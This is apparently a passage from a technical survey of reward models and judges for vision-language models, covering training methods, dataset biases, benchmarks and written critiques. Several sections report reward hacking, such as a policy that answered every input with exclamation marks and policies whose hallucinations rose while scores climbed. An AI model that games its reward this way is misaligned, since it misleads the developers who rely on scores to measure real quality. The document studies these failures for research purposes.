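For LLaVA-RLHF, Sun and colleagues built the reward model by training the 13-billion-parameter version of their fine-tuned LLaVA on 10,000 human comparisons. To create the comparisons, they took some of LLaVA's conversations that they had kept out of fine-tuning and had the fine-tuned model regenerate the last response in each. The reward model then scored the policy's answers to about 72,000 other prompts, most of which were the opening questions of conversations. They left out the later questions because any hallucinations in LLaVA's example answers to the earlier ones would have become part of the prompt.

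In preliminary runs, the reward model sometimes failed to detect hallucinations in the policy's answers. This allows reward hacking, in which a policy's scores rise although people don't find its answers any better. Both models came from the same kind of fine-tuned LLaVA and were weak in the same way at matching text to images. If both misread a closed laptop as open, an answer that mentions "an open laptop" isn't penalized and may even score higher for being specific.

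Earlier work on text-only models dealt with this by repeatedly collecting new comparisons of the policy's latest answers. Sun and colleagues considered that too expensive and doubted that more comparisons would make the reward model much better at distinguishing good answers about images from bad ones.

For each photo from COCO, the reward model received five captions written by people. For each question from A-OKVQA, a multiple-choice collection that requires outside knowledge, it received three written explanations of the answer. It had this extra information both while training on the comparisons and while scoring the policy's answers. The policy never received it, so it can answer questions about images that have no captions.

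Two rules supplemented the score. Where a question had a known answer, such as "yes" or option B, the policy lost points for giving a different one. It also lost points for length, because reinforcement learning tended to lengthen answers, and longer ones contained more hallucinations.

With these changes, reinforcement learning raised the 7-billion-parameter model's LLaVA-Bench score from 86.3 to 94.1 and the 13-billion-parameter model's from 85.2 to 95.6. The smaller model gained much more on reasoning questions (from 95.0 to 109.5) than on detailed descriptions (from 74.6 to 79.0). Some of the improvement may come from longer answers, since Sun and colleagues note that automatic evaluators may favour wordy ones.

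One of their examples shows how captions can leave mistakes undetected. Asked where a photo was taken, the fine-tuned model answered that it was at the Houston airport. After reinforcement learning, the model named the baggage claim area of George Bush Intercontinental Airport and said that a sign gave the airport's name. In the reference answer, the only evidence for a Houston airport is a slogan welcoming people to the city. Captions help catch statements they contradict, but five captions of a busy terminal are unlikely to identify the airport. Similarly, captions that mention a laptop but not whether it is open would not expose the mistake about the laptop.

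### Scoring several answers together

Scoring each answer in a separate pass wastes work, because the model has to process the same image every time. Yang and colleagues put the prompt and all $N$ answers into one sequence, with a marker between answers. The head converts the hidden state at the end of each answer into that answer's score $r_i$, and training minimises

$$L = -\log \frac{e^{r_{\text{best}}}}{\sum_{i=1}^{N} e^{r_i}}.$$

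With two answers, this is the Bradley–Terry loss. Suppose the accurate description of the cups and laptop scores 1.5, the one with a single mistake scores 0.8 and the one with two mistakes scores 0.3. The best answer's share is then 0.56 and the loss is 0.59. The loss doesn't depend on the order of the other two answers. A version that used the whole ranking did slightly worse, averaging 63.8 on the six benchmarks compared with 64.8.

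In this arrangement, only the second answer's score can reflect a comparison between the two. Yang and colleagues therefore shuffled the answers during training, so that an answer's position would not predict whether it won.

If the image or video and the prompt take up $V$ tokens and each answer takes up $a$ tokens, scoring $N$ answers separately means processing $N(V+a)$ tokens, while scoring them jointly means processing $V+Na$. For four answers of 100 tokens about a video of 12,000 tokens, separate scoring takes 48,400 tokens and joint scoring takes 12,400, a ratio of 3.9. For four answers of 500 tokens about an image of 1,000 tokens, the ratio is only 2. Measured speedups were similar, with joint scoring of four answers up to 3.9 times as fast for video and about twice as fast for images.

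The effect of joint scoring on accuracy depended on the starting model. Yang and colleagues trained both kinds of reward model on the same 73,000 examples. With Molmo2-4B, joint scoring averaged 64.8 on the six benchmarks and separate scoring averaged 54.0. With Qwen3-VL-4B, the averages were 65.1 and 63.0. Separate scoring with Qwen was better on all three benchmarks made of image pairs, while joint scoring was better on video and at picking the best of four answers. When they trained the joint-scoring Molmo2 model on all 436,000 examples, its average rose to 71.2, compared with 69.5 for GPT-5 as a judge.

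They then used both kinds of reward model to train Molmo2-4B with group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a form of reinforcement learning that samples several answers to each prompt (four in this case) and makes those that score above the group's average more likely. WildVision, one of the tests below, uses real users' questions and measures how often a GPT-4 judge prefers the model's answer.

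| Molmo2-4B | WildVision | LLaVA-Bench | MMHal-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 54.6% | 92.4 | 3.98 |
| Trained with joint scoring | 60.2% | 97.0 | 4.25 |
| Trained with separate scoring, best of four runs | 55.8% | 91.6 | 4.17 |

Two of the four runs with separate scoring ended in reward hacking. In one, the policy answered every input with a string of exclamation marks. In the other, its hallucination rate rose from 39.6 to 52.1 per cent. A run with a much stronger KL penalty and a lower learning rate avoided this and had a hallucination rate of 38.5 per cent, but its WildVision score fell below its starting value, to 53.4.

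Yang and colleagues credit joint scoring with preventing such failures, arguing that comparing the answers directly gives a more informative signal. Other differences may have contributed. The KL penalty was weighted at 0.05 in the joint-scoring run but 0.02 in the two runs that failed, so those policies had more freedom to drift. Separate scoring had also produced a much less accurate reward model from Molmo2 in the earlier comparison.

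### Learning how the pairs were made

A reward model can get nearly every pair in its own dataset right and still do badly on pairs from other datasets. Amirloo and colleagues, at Apple, trained reward models on POVID, RLHF-V and VLFeedback and tested each on held-out pairs from all three. The last row of the table shows results for LLaVA 1.6 7B, which was prompted to judge the pairs without being trained on any of them.

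| Model | Trained on | Correct on POVID | Correct on RLHF-V | Correct on VLFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA 1.5 7B | POVID | 99% | 24% | 56% |
| LLaVA 1.5 7B | RLHF-V | 12% | 86% | 52% |
| LLaVA 1.5 7B | VLFeedback | 61% | 54% | 81% |
| LLaVA 1.6 7B | POVID | 99% | 34% | 59% |
| LLaVA 1.6 7B | POVID and RLHF-V | 97% | 68% | 63% |
| LLaVA 1.6 7B | VLFeedback | 76% | 53% | 82% |
| LLaVA 1.6 7B | Nothing (prompted as a judge) | 93% | 82% | 79% |

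A reward model that had learned nothing relevant to RLHF-V would rank about half of its pairs correctly. The one trained on POVID ranked only 24 per cent correctly, and reversing its choices would raise that to 76 per cent. It must therefore have learned a real difference between the answers, but usually scored the wrong one higher.

Amirloo and colleagues suggest that editing explains the difference. The edited answer is the rejected one in POVID and the chosen one in RLHF-V, so a reward model that prefers unedited text would be right on nearly every POVID pair but fail on RLHF-V. VLFeedback contains no edited answers, and both of these reward models scored close to chance on it, which fits the explanation.

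A formula from Li, Fan and colleagues makes the mechanism clearer. Write $d$ for the hidden state of the chosen answer minus that of the rejected one. If the language model stays frozen and training includes an ordinary penalty of strength $\lambda$ on large weights, the best linear head satisfies

$$w = \frac{\beta}{\lambda}\, \mathbb{E}\big[\sigma(-\beta\, w \cdot d)\; d\,\big],$$

where $\beta$ scales the scores in the loss. The factor $\sigma(-\beta\, w \cdot d)$ is the probability that the head assigns to the wrong order. The weights are thus an average of the differences between chosen and rejected answers, with the most emphasis on pairs that the head still gets wrong. Anything that consistently distinguishes the two sides becomes part of the score, whether or not it has to do with quality.

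Suppose hidden states record two properties, faithfulness and traces of editing, and the traces are twice as strong. In POVID the chosen answer is more faithful and less edited, so the difference between the chosen and rejected answers is $d = (1, -2)$, and a head trained on such pairs has weights proportional to $(1, -2)$. On a POVID pair, it scores the chosen answer higher by $1 + 4 = 5$. In RLHF-V the chosen answer is more faithful but more edited, so $d = (1, 2)$ and the head scores the chosen answer lower, with a difference of $1 - 4 = -3$. The head gives faithfulness a positive weight, but the penalty for editing is larger. Training on equal numbers of both kinds of pair would cancel the editing terms and leave weights proportional to $(1, 0)$.

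The combined training set in the table had a similar effect, raising accuracy on RLHF-V from 34 to 68 per cent. The bias may not have cancelled completely because POVID has about three times as many pairs as RLHF-V. The untrained judge still did better than this reward model on both RLHF-V and VLFeedback, so training had replaced a fairly good general ability to compare answers with a narrower one.

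The consequences were worse in reinforcement learning. With the POVID reward model, the policy's answers collapsed under both algorithms Amirloo and colleagues tried. Training with the VLFeedback reward model was stable but didn't reliably beat DPO on POVID's pairs. The better of the two algorithms scored 87.5 on POPE, where DPO scored 88.1, and 80.2 on LLaVA-Bench, where DPO scored 78.1. Policies with higher rewards did no better on the benchmarks than policies that a stronger KL penalty kept closer to the reference model.

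DPO therefore worked with the same POVID pairs that had produced an unusable reward model, probably because it only has to raise and lower the probabilities of answers in the dataset. Reinforcement learning requires the reward model to rank new answers. GPT-4V has edited none of these, so a learned preference for unedited text doesn't help the reward model rank them.

Li, Fan and colleagues ran the same risk with their own data. They took captions from the web and changed a fact, for example turning "a red fence" into "a blue fence", and always used the original as the chosen answer. In about two thirds of the pairs, the rejected caption was made by substituting words and was exactly as long as the original. The rest came from cruder changes, such as shuffling sentences or using another image's caption. They trained only a linear head on these pairs and used human preference labels only to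 select the layer.

To find out whether the head was merely detecting edits, they also edited captions without making them false. The head on a 2-billion-parameter model scored the original higher than these edits 51 per cent of the time, which is about chance. It scored the original higher at least 93 per cent of the time when the edit introduced a mistake, so it had evidently learned to detect mistakes. The head on an 8-billion-parameter model also passed the test on edits that introduced mistakes, but it scored the original higher than an accurate edit only 29 per cent of the time, so it had picked up some other bias.

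Another of their heads learned from pairs in which a person had written the chosen caption and the policy had written the rejected one. It was right on only 36 per cent of the pairs in a benchmark where models had written both answers. When it picked from the policy's own captions, its choices had more hallucinations than random picks. People's captions were probably more accurate on average, but the head learned to recognise human writing.

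### Three benchmarks

A benchmark for reward models is a set of pairs with trusted labels. A model's accuracy is the share of pairs in which it ranks the chosen answer higher, and guessing gets 50 per cent. The same pairs can also be used to test judges.

*VL-RewardBench* (Li, Wei and colleagues, 2024) contains 1,250 pairs: 749 about hallucination, 318 about reasoning and 183 about general requests. For hallucination and general requests, the researchers took pairs from five existing datasets, including POVID, RLHF-V, RLAIF-V and VLFeedback, and kept those that four small models all got wrong. People then checked the labels and discarded about three quarters of these pairs as mislabelled or ambiguous. For reasoning, GPT-4o drafted labels for pairs of responses of similar length, and people corrected the labels.

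This selection makes small models look worse than they are. Qwen2-VL-7B was right on only 28 per cent of the pairs, but it was one of the four models used for the filtering, so many pairs are in the benchmark because it failed on them. The pairs were not selected for larger models' failures in this way, and GPT-4o was still right on only 66 per cent.

In *Multimodal RewardBench*, Yasunaga, Zettlemoyer and Ghazvininejad (2025) relied more on experts, whom they paid $250 an hour. Their 5,211 pairs cover correctness, general preference, knowledge, reasoning, safety and short questions about images. For exam and mathematics questions, they sampled ten answers from one model and paired a right answer with a wrong one, so that style wouldn't reveal the winner. Experts then read the reasoning behind the right answers, and 40 per cent of the examples were removed because that reasoning was flawed.

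The remaining labels come from known answers. In some safety pairs, for example, the prompt is a photo of a person with a question about whether the person is rich or poor, and the chosen answer is that this is unclear.

Multimodal RewardBench 2 has four sets of 1,000 pairs each, on generating images from text, editing images, producing text and images together, and reasoning about images. Li, Fan and colleagues describe the labels in all three benchmarks as human. This one is the least relevant to models that answer in text, since only 350 pairs in the reasoning set have text-only answers.

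| Benchmark | Pairs | Best score in the first tests | Best later score |
|---|---|---|---|
| VL-RewardBench, average of three categories | 1,250 | 62.5 (Gemini 1.5 Pro) | 82.2 (Yang and colleagues' joint scoring) |
| Multimodal RewardBench | 5,211 | 72 (Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet) | 82.4 (Gemini 2.5 Pro) |
| Multimodal RewardBench 2 | 4,000 | 76.3 (Gemini 3 Pro) | 77.0 (MJ1) |

The later scores come from 2026 papers, but the proprietary models tested in them date from 2025, so the newest models may well score higher. MJ1, Kumar and colleagues' judge, records what is in each image and checks the answers' claims against those notes before scoring them. Its lead over Gemini 3 Pro comes from the image-generation and editing sets. On reasoning, Gemini 3 Pro leads 79.5 to 76.4.

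The score of 82.2 on VL-RewardBench warrants more caution. Yang and colleagues trained their reward model on POVID, RLAIF-V, VLFeedback and WildVision, which are four of the benchmark's seven sources, and they report no check for shared examples. When they increased the training data from 73,000 examples to 436,000, the score on VL-RewardBench rose from 62.1 to 82.2, while the score on Multimodal RewardBench fell from 73.8 to 73.2. Overlap between the training data and VL-RewardBench would explain this pattern, but the pattern doesn't prove that there was overlap. GPT-5's score of 75.0 in the same comparison is probably a safer estimate of how well a good judge can do.

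Overlap between training and test data has inflated other results. Li, Fan and colleagues found that 326 of VL-RewardBench's pairs match RLAIF-V's training data. On those pairs, models fine-tuned on RLAIF-V were right 80 per cent of the time, while models without that training were right 60 to 64 per cent of the time. The fine-tuned models had no advantage on the other pairs.

An average also depends on how it is weighted, and it can hide large differences between reward models. *InternLM-XComposer2.5-Reward* (2025) reports that its 7-billion-parameter reward model scores 65.8 on VL-RewardBench when every pair counts equally and 70.0 when every category does. In tests by Chen and colleagues, this model and Skywork-VL-Reward had almost the same category average (68.6 and 68.8). But Skywork was right on 79.8 per cent of the hallucination pairs and InternLM on 65.3, while InternLM was right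 on 80.1 per cent of the general requests and Skywork on 65.8. Skywork is therefore the better choice for a developer who wants fewer hallucinations.

A single category can reverse a ranking. On Multimodal RewardBench, the head that Li, Fan and colleagues built on a 2-billion-parameter model scored 70.8 overall, and the one they built on an 8-billion-parameter model scored 65.9. The smaller model's head did better in only one category, pairs on social bias, where it was right 99.8 per cent of the time and the larger model's head was right 18.7 per cent of the time. They attribute this gap to answer length, because one head tended to give longer answers lower scores and the other tended to give them higher scores. On the five categories they considered informative, the larger model's head led by 65.8 to 60.2.

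### From benchmark scores to practical use

Reward models are commonly used for best-of-N sampling, which generates N answers and keeps the one with the highest score. Li, Wei and colleagues had judges select answers to MMMU-Pro, a set of college-level exam questions about images, and compared the resulting accuracy with each judge's score on VL-RewardBench. The correlation was above 0.9, where 1 is a perfect linear relationship. A developer could conclude that the benchmark is a good way to choose a reward model.

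That conclusion goes beyond the evidence. VL-RewardBench draws some of its reasoning pairs from MMMU-Pro, so the two tests overlap. The judges also varied widely in ability, and a model that is better at exam questions will usually be better at judging answers to them. The result comes from judges that generate a verdict, so it isn't direct evidence about reward models that output a number.

Li, Fan and colleagues tested the link for linear heads. They sorted their edited captions by how much each edit changed the score from CLIP, a model that measures how well a text matches an image. They trained one head on edits that CLIP could detect and a second on edits it couldn't, often because they came too late in a long caption for CLIP to process. The two heads scored about the same on the informative categories of Multimodal RewardBench, at 59.7 and 60.3. On VL-RewardBench, the second head did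 better on hallucination pairs (78.4 versus 72.0), while the first did better on reasoning pairs (63.4 versus 56.8).

The tie shows that one benchmark's average can hide an important difference. The difference appeared in a category of another benchmark, so these results also support reading benchmarks by category.

Their second experiment gives more reason to doubt benchmarks. They sampled answers from the policies they wanted to improve and labeled them automatically, using CHAIR for captions and known answers for questions. They then used 3,462 pairs of correct and incorrect answers to train a head on a 2-billion-parameter model. When this head picked the best of 16 captions, the share with an invented object was 5.1 points lower than for captions the policies produced without sampling. A head trained on edited captions had brought no such improvement. Yet on VL-RewardBench the new head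 scored only 61.5, against 67.9 for the head it replaced, and its accuracy on hallucination pairs fell from 76.9 to 68.8.

The gain is narrower than it sounds, because CHAIR both supplied the labels for captions and measured the result. The head may have learned to prefer captions that name fewer objects, and CHAIR can't detect mistakes other than naming objects that aren't in the image. Benchmark scores also didn't fall in every case. On the reasoning set of Multimodal RewardBench 2, the new head scored 53.9 and the old one 53.3. On a 4-billion-parameter model, a head that had first learned from edited captions gained a point on VL-RewardBench after training on the policies' answers.

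How much a reward model helps also depends on the answers it chooses from. Li, Fan and colleagues sampled 16 answers to each of 500 difficult questions from an 8-billion-parameter model that was often confidently wrong. Taking the most common answer gave 66.8 per cent accuracy. Using the head on the 2-billion-parameter model to choose gave 77.6 per cent. The head on the 8-billion-parameter model gave 74.0 per cent, although it scores higher on VL-RewardBench. An untrained judge that used a model's own probabilities reached 76.0 per cent. On two standard sets of exam and mathematics questions, the most common answer was usually right, and taking it beat using the head by 1.4 to 3.8 points.

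These findings are mostly compatible with the correlation above 0.9. The judges that Li, Wei and colleagues tested had category averages from 34 to 62.5 on VL-RewardBench, while the heads in these comparisons were within about 7 points of one another. A benchmark can separate good judges from poor ones without being able to rank judges of similar quality. The tasks also differed, since exam questions have one right answer and captions can be wrong in many ways. The two studies conflict only if the correlation is taken to mean that the higher-scoring of two similar reward models will work better on any task. Li, Fan and colleagues have good counterexamples to that claim, though they come from single training runs.

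They recommend testing a reward model on samples from the policy it will be used with, which also shows how much better its choices could be. In one set of captions from a 2-billion-parameter policy, 34.6 per cent contained an invented object without any selection. Using the new head to choose among 16 samples reduced this to 31.2 per cent, while a perfect choice would have reduced it to 6.6 per cent.

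## Adding written critiques to the labels

A score doesn't include the reason for it, so some developers have tried adding written critiques. A reward model can write a critique before it scores an answer, a judge can learn from critiques written by others, and a policy can use a critique to revise its answer.

### Writing a critique before the score

The reward model that Zhang and colleagues trained on the MM-RLHF annotators' written reasons has two outputs. The ordinary language output writes a critique $c$ of the answer $y$. A scoring head then produces a number from the image, prompt, answer and critique. Each output has its own loss:

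$$L_{\text{critique}} = -\sum_t \log \pi_\theta(c_t \mid x, y, c_{<t}), \qquad L_{\text{score}} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w,c_w) - r(x,y_l,c_l)\big).$$

Training minimises the sum of a critique loss and a scoring loss. The critique loss is the supervised fine-tuning loss on a reference critique, and the scoring loss is the Bradley–Terry loss with a critique added to each answer. During training, the scoring head receives the reference critiques because the model's own are unreliable at first. After training, there is no reference critique, so the model writes its own and uses it to score the answer.

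The annotators' notes were accurate but short. For example, one question was whether a map showed a higher poverty rate for California than for Alaska. One response correctly answered yes but gave the wrong range for California, and the annotator noted only that the answer was correct and the description incorrect. Zhang and colleagues had GPT-4o expand such notes into full paragraphs and told it not to add speculation.

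They tested the reward model on 170 pairs from their own dataset. The pairs come from only 46 questions, and the stricter of their two measures counts a question as correct only if the model ranks every pair of answers to that question correctly.

| Reward model | Pairs ranked correctly | Questions with every pair correct |
|---|---|---|
| Trained without critiques | 75% | 50% |
| Trained on the annotators' short notes | 79% | 57% |
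| Trained on the expanded notes | 85% | 67% |
| Same model, given human critiques during the test | 93% | 87% |

Zhang and colleagues report a gain of 5 points from the short notes and a total gain of 17 from the expanded notes. Both depend on a score of 50 per cent for the model without critiques, which looks like a mistake. Their results by category imply that this model got 26 of the 46 questions right, or 57 per cent, the same as the model trained on short notes. The model trained on expanded notes got 31 right. Five more questions could easily be luck, although the steady rise in the share of correct pairs suggests that critiques did help a little.

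Human critiques raised the total from 31 to 40, which is harder to attribute to chance. Five of the nine extra questions had short answers and three were multiple-choice. With its own critiques, the model had already ranked the answers to all ten long-answer questions correctly. The model therefore seems to struggle mainly with writing a correct critique, especially when it has to work out the answer first. It can usually turn a correct critique into a correct score. The exception is safety, where it got only one of six questions right with either its own critiques or human ones.

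The human critiques may also make the scoring look better than it is, because the annotators who wrote them had ranked the answers. A critique saying that an answer is correct but its description is not reveals much of the ranking. The scoring head was trained only on reference critiques, so unfamiliar wording may partly explain why it does worse with the model's own critiques.

Results on 46 questions from the model's own dataset can't show that it works elsewhere, and on VL-RewardBench it ranked only 50 per cent of pairs correctly, no better than guessing. In *R1-Reward*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2025) tested the method itself on a larger scale by training two reward models from Qwen2.5-VL-7B on the same 200,000 pairs. The model that produced only a score ranked 56.4 per cent of VL-RewardBench pairs correctly, while the model that wrote a critique first ranked 60.8 per cent correctly,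 about 55 more of the 1,250 pairs. GPT-4o had written all the training critiques, so the method can help even without human notes.

### Teaching a judge to give reasons

Xiong, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *LLaVA-Critic*, trained an open model to do the judging that developers had been paying GPT-4V and GPT-4o to do. Their dataset has about 113,000 examples in two formats:

- 72,782 examples contain an image, a question, one answer, the criteria, a score and a reason, and some also include a reference answer. GPT-4o wrote the scores and reasons.
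- 40,100 examples contain an image, a question, two answers, the criteria, a preference and a reason. The preferences came from VLFeedback, LLaVA-RLHF and RLHF-V, and GPT-4o wrote reasons to fit them.

The model learned to reproduce both the judgement and the reason for it. In one example, two answers describe a small train, and the stated reason for preferring one is that it correctly counts four cars, while the other counts six.

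Training made LLaVA-Critic a much better judge. On a benchmark with instructions it had not seen in training, the 7-billion-parameter version agreed with people on 68.9 per cent of pairs, excluding ties, up from 55.0 per cent before training. GPT-4o agreed with people on 73.6 per cent. LLaVA-Critic did much worse on MM-RLHF's 170 pairs, choosing correctly in only 35 per cent when it compared two answers directly. Zhang and colleagues suggest that it had overfitted to conversations and everyday photos.

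Xiong and colleagues also used LLaVA-Critic to label pairs for DPO. In each of three rounds, the policy gave five answers to each prompt, LLaVA-Critic compared every possible pairing in both orders, and the best and worst answers became a preference pair. This raised the policy's LLaVA-Bench score from 90.7 to 100.3. Most of that gain didn't depend on training the judge, since the same policy reached 98.6 when the untrained model chose the pairs. On MMHal-Bench, labels from LLaVA-RLHF's reward model, which doesn't write reasons, worked slightly better than LLaVA-Critic's (4.01 against 3.91).

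These comparisons don't show whether the reasons helped, because LLaVA-Critic also differs from its rivals in other ways. A later project that used the same pairs provides better evidence.

### Rewarding the right verdict

In *LLaVA-Critic-R1*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) removed GPT-4o's reasons from LLaVA-Critic's 40,000 pairs. They then used reinforcement learning to train Qwen2.5-VL-7B to write its own reasoning followed by a verdict. The reward was 0.9 for a correct verdict plus 0.1 for the required format, regardless of what the reasoning said. For comparison, they also trained the model to imitate GPT-4o's reasons.

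| Training of Qwen2.5-VL-7B | VL-RewardBench | MM-RLHF's 170 pairs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50.7 | 71.8 |
| Imitating the preferences and GPT-4o's reasons | 51.9 | 72.1 |
| Reinforcement learning, rewarding only the format | 55.6 | 69.6 |
| Reinforcement learning, rewarding correct verdicts and the format | 61.5 | 74.7 |

Imitating the reasons made almost no difference, while reinforcement learning on the same pairs gained about 11 points on VL-RewardBench. Some of VL-RewardBench's pairs come from the same sources as the training data, but that applies to both methods. Imitation probably helped less because it trains a judge to sound like GPT-4o whether or not its verdict is right, while reinforcement learning favours reasoning that tends to lead to a correct verdict. Imitation may still be useful as a first step. A model that imitated LLaVA-Critic's full dataset before reinforcement learning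 scored 77.0 on MM-RLHF's pairs, but only 57.9 on VL-RewardBench.

Learning to judge also made the model better at answering. Its average rose from 58.6 to 60.7 on general questions about images and from 42.1 to 45.8 on visual reasoning. Rewarding only the format raised the reasoning average to 43.9 but lowered the general average to 57.4, so having the model write out its reasoning can't account for the whole improvement. Wang and colleagues suggest that the model's perception improved because it had to work out which of two answers matched the image.

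Zhang, Lu and colleagues trained the judge R1-Reward by imitation and then reinforcement learning. GPT-4o compared the two answers in each of their 200,000 pairs, with up to three attempts to reach the recorded verdict. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B to imitate these comparisons, then used reinforcement learning on only the harder pairs, where GPT-4o had needed more than one attempt or had never succeeded. The judge scored 64.8 per cent on VL-RewardBench after imitation and 71.9 per cent after reinforcement learning, compared with 60.8 per cent for the reward model that wrote a critique of each answer separately. The researchers attribute the imitation-trained judge's lead over that reward model mainly to judging both answers together.

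R1-Reward's final score on VL-RewardBench probably overstates its general ability, because part of its training data came from RLAIF-V, which overlaps with the benchmark. But R1-Reward also scored 82.2 per cent on Multimodal RewardBench, compared with 70.8 for GPT-4o, and the researchers report minimal overlap there.

Rewarding only the verdict had a side effect. The judge sometimes reasoned that the second answer was better and then chose the first. If that choice happened to match the label, training reinforced the contradiction. Zhang, Lu and colleagues therefore had another model check whether the verdict followed from the reasoning, and used this reward:

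$$R = R_{\text{verdict}} \times (1 + 0.5\, R_{\text{consistent}}) + 0.5\, R_{\text{format}}.$$

Each component is 0 or 1. If the output is in the required format, the reward is 2 for a correct verdict that follows from the reasoning, 1.5 for a correct verdict that contradicts it, and 0.5 for any wrong verdict. Because the consistency term is multiplied by the correctness term, consistent reasoning adds no reward when the verdict is wrong.

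They also had to stop training from collapsing. Their starting algorithm measures how many standard deviations each verdict's reward is from the batch average. If 255 verdicts in a batch are right and one is wrong, the wrong one's reward is 16 standard deviations below the average and can dominate the update. They kept training stable by discarding verdicts more than three standard deviations from the average and limiting the size of each update. Without these changes, the model ended up producing garbled text.

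### Requiring visual evidence

Because judges often make little use of the image, Kumar and colleagues fixed the order in which MJ1 writes:

1. It describes what each image shows.
2. It lists the claims in each answer.
3. It checks the claims against its description.
4. It evaluates both answers on each criterion.
5. It gives each answer a score from 1 to 10, with no ties.

The description comes first because models pay less attention to an image as they generate more text. In the cups example, the judge would write that the image shows three cups and a closed laptop before considering the claim that there are four. If it miscounted in the description, though, it would reject the correct answer.

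The order helped slightly even without training. On 500 pairs of edited images, the untrained model's accuracy was 66.2 per cent with these steps and 62.4 per cent with open-ended reasoning. On 500 pairs about reasoning, it was 55.1 and 53.4 per cent, a difference that could be due to chance. Training helped far more, raising accuracy on the full reasoning set from 57.3 to 76.4 per cent.

That training rewarded correct verdicts and consistency when the answers changed order. To test consistency, Kumar and colleagues swapped the answers, swapped the labels in the judge's notes to match, deleted its evaluation and scores, and had it write them again. The judge earned the consistency reward if it still preferred the same answer. This largely removed its bias toward whichever answer came first.

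### Using critiques as advice

*DRESS* (Chen, Sikka and colleagues, 2024) gave critiques to the policy. An early version of the model answered questions, and GPT-4 scored the answers from 1 to 4 and wrote two kinds of comment. A critique named the answer's strengths and weaknesses in five to seven words, and a refinement explained how to improve it. For the answer "Four cups stand beside an open laptop", the critique might be "Wrong cup count, wrong laptop state", and the refinement might be to recount the cups and check whether the laptop is open.

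They used the critiques as labels on the answers. During training, the model received the image, the question, the score as a word from "bad" to "excellent", and the critique, and it learned to reproduce the answer that had earned them. The loss for the answer $y_j$ given on turn $j$ is

$$L = -\log \pi_\theta\big(y_j \mid x, n_j, c_j, \{y_k, n_k, c_k, s_k\}_{k<j}\big),$$

where $n$ is the score, $c$ the critique and $s$ the refinement. Bad answers can stay in the training data because the model learns them as responses to a "bad" label. When people use the model, developers always give it the label "excellent" and the critique "Nice response", so that it produces the kind of answer it has learned to associate with them.

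The refinements train the model to revise its answers. When an answer scored poorly, Chen and colleagues gave the model that answer and GPT-4's advice, collected a new attempt and had GPT-4 assess that too. The last turn was a reference answer with the highest score. A user who tells the trained model to recount the cups is giving the kind of advice used in its training.

GPT-4 gave DRESS an average helpfulness score of 74.7, compared with 72.6 for InstructBLIP and 56.3 for LLaVA. With one of two captioning prompts, 3.3 per cent of DRESS's captions mentioned an object that wasn't in the image, compared with 3.5 per cent for InstructBLIP and 31.1 per cent for LLaVA. The three systems differ in their language models and training data as well as in feedback, so the whole difference can't be attributed to the critiques.

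GPT-4 relied on COCO's captions and object locations without seeing the images, so it could not tell that a laptop was closed unless a caption mentioned it. The supplement to *DRESS* (2024) reports that human checkers still judged 91 per cent of its critiques and 96 per cent of its refinements appropriate.

Advice can also produce ordinary preference pairs, as when Ji and colleagues made pairs from revised answers for Align-Anything. *UniEvo-VL* (2026) describes a similar use in image generation, where one model criticises an image and another uses the criticism to rewrite the prompt. In both cases, a bad critique does most harm if nobody checks the revision, which may be worse than the original.

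### Cost and reliability

A linear head scores an answer in one pass, while a 200-token critique adds 200 steps because the model generates one token at a time. If a policy gave four answers to each of LLaVA-RLHF's 72,000 prompts, a 200-token critique of each answer would add about 58 million tokens. LLaVA-Critic outputs its preference before its reasons, so a developer who only wants labels could stop it early. MM-RLHF's reward model, R1-Reward and MJ1 can't be stopped early because they need the critique to reach a score.

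Sampling several critiques takes even more compute, and the results are mixed. Zhang and colleagues averaged the scores from several critiques by the MM-RLHF reward model, and accuracy fell because an occasional critique was wrong. R1-Reward improved from 71.9 to 76.5 per cent on VL-RewardBench when it used the majority verdict from 15 judgements of each pair. Voting may handle a bad critique better because that critique gets only one vote, whereas one extreme score can shift an average a long way.

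Zhang, Lu and colleagues also found that at least one of the 15 verdicts was right for almost every pair, and took this as a sign that R1-Reward could eventually classify every pair correctly. This is very weak evidence, because a judge that picked between the two options by flipping a coin 15 times would be right at least once on all but about one pair in 33,000.

A critique can also read well without justifying the verdict. In one of R1-Reward's examples, both answers correctly give 19 as the number of club members who went to the zoo fewer than twice. The judge first misreads the question, then corrects itself and concludes that both answers are right. Its instructions don't allow a tie, so it chooses the longer answer for explaining its steps. The reasoning is sensible, but it supports little more than a preference for detail. Cai and colleagues found that explanations inside the answers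 can mislead judges in the same way.

### Whether the critique causes the score

When LLaVA-Critic compares answers, it writes its preference before its reason, so the reason can't have influenced the preference. Learning to write reasons might have changed how the model judges, but the particular reason it gives is a justification after the fact. This matters to developers who read critiques to find out why an answer scored badly, because they are assuming that the critique affected the score.

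MM-RLHF provides the best evidence that critiques have a causal effect on scores. The scores improved when human critiques replaced the model's own, with the images, questions and answers unchanged. The scoring head must therefore have used the critiques, at least outside safety. The experiment doesn't show how much the scoring head relies on them, because it also receives the image and the answer.

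The evidence for R1-Reward is weaker. Its consistency reward makes the verdict agree with the reasoning, but a judge could do this by choosing a verdict early and writing reasoning to match. Without this reward, verdicts sometimes contradicted the reasoning, which shows that a judge can reach the right verdict without following its written argument.

MJ1's swapping test has a similar limitation. A judge that ignored its written observations and compared the answers directly would pass as easily as one that relied on them. When Kumar and colleagues gave the untrained model blank images or images from other questions, its accuracy fell close to chance. The image therefore affected its verdicts, but the model could have used the image without relying on its written observations. They acknowledge that a model might in principle earn the reward with coherent reasoning unrelated to the image.

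A stricter test would keep the image and both answers fixed, change one fact in the critique, such as "three cups" to "four cups", and have the model finish its judgement. If the verdict changed to match, it would depend at least partly on the critique. That wouldn't necessarily make the model a better judge, since a model that follows its critique closely will also follow it when the critique is wrong.

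## Training on the pairs so that the image counts

A policy can learn from preference pairs without relying on the images, much as a judge can reach its verdict without relying on its critique. If the chosen answers share a style, the policy can lower its loss just by learning to prefer that style.

### Training with the images removed

To test for this failure, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *mDPO*, trained Bunny-v1.0-3B, a small open model, with DPO on 10,000 pairs from VLFeedback, once with the images and once without them. The model trained without images did about as well on MMHal-Bench as the one trained with them, or slightly better.

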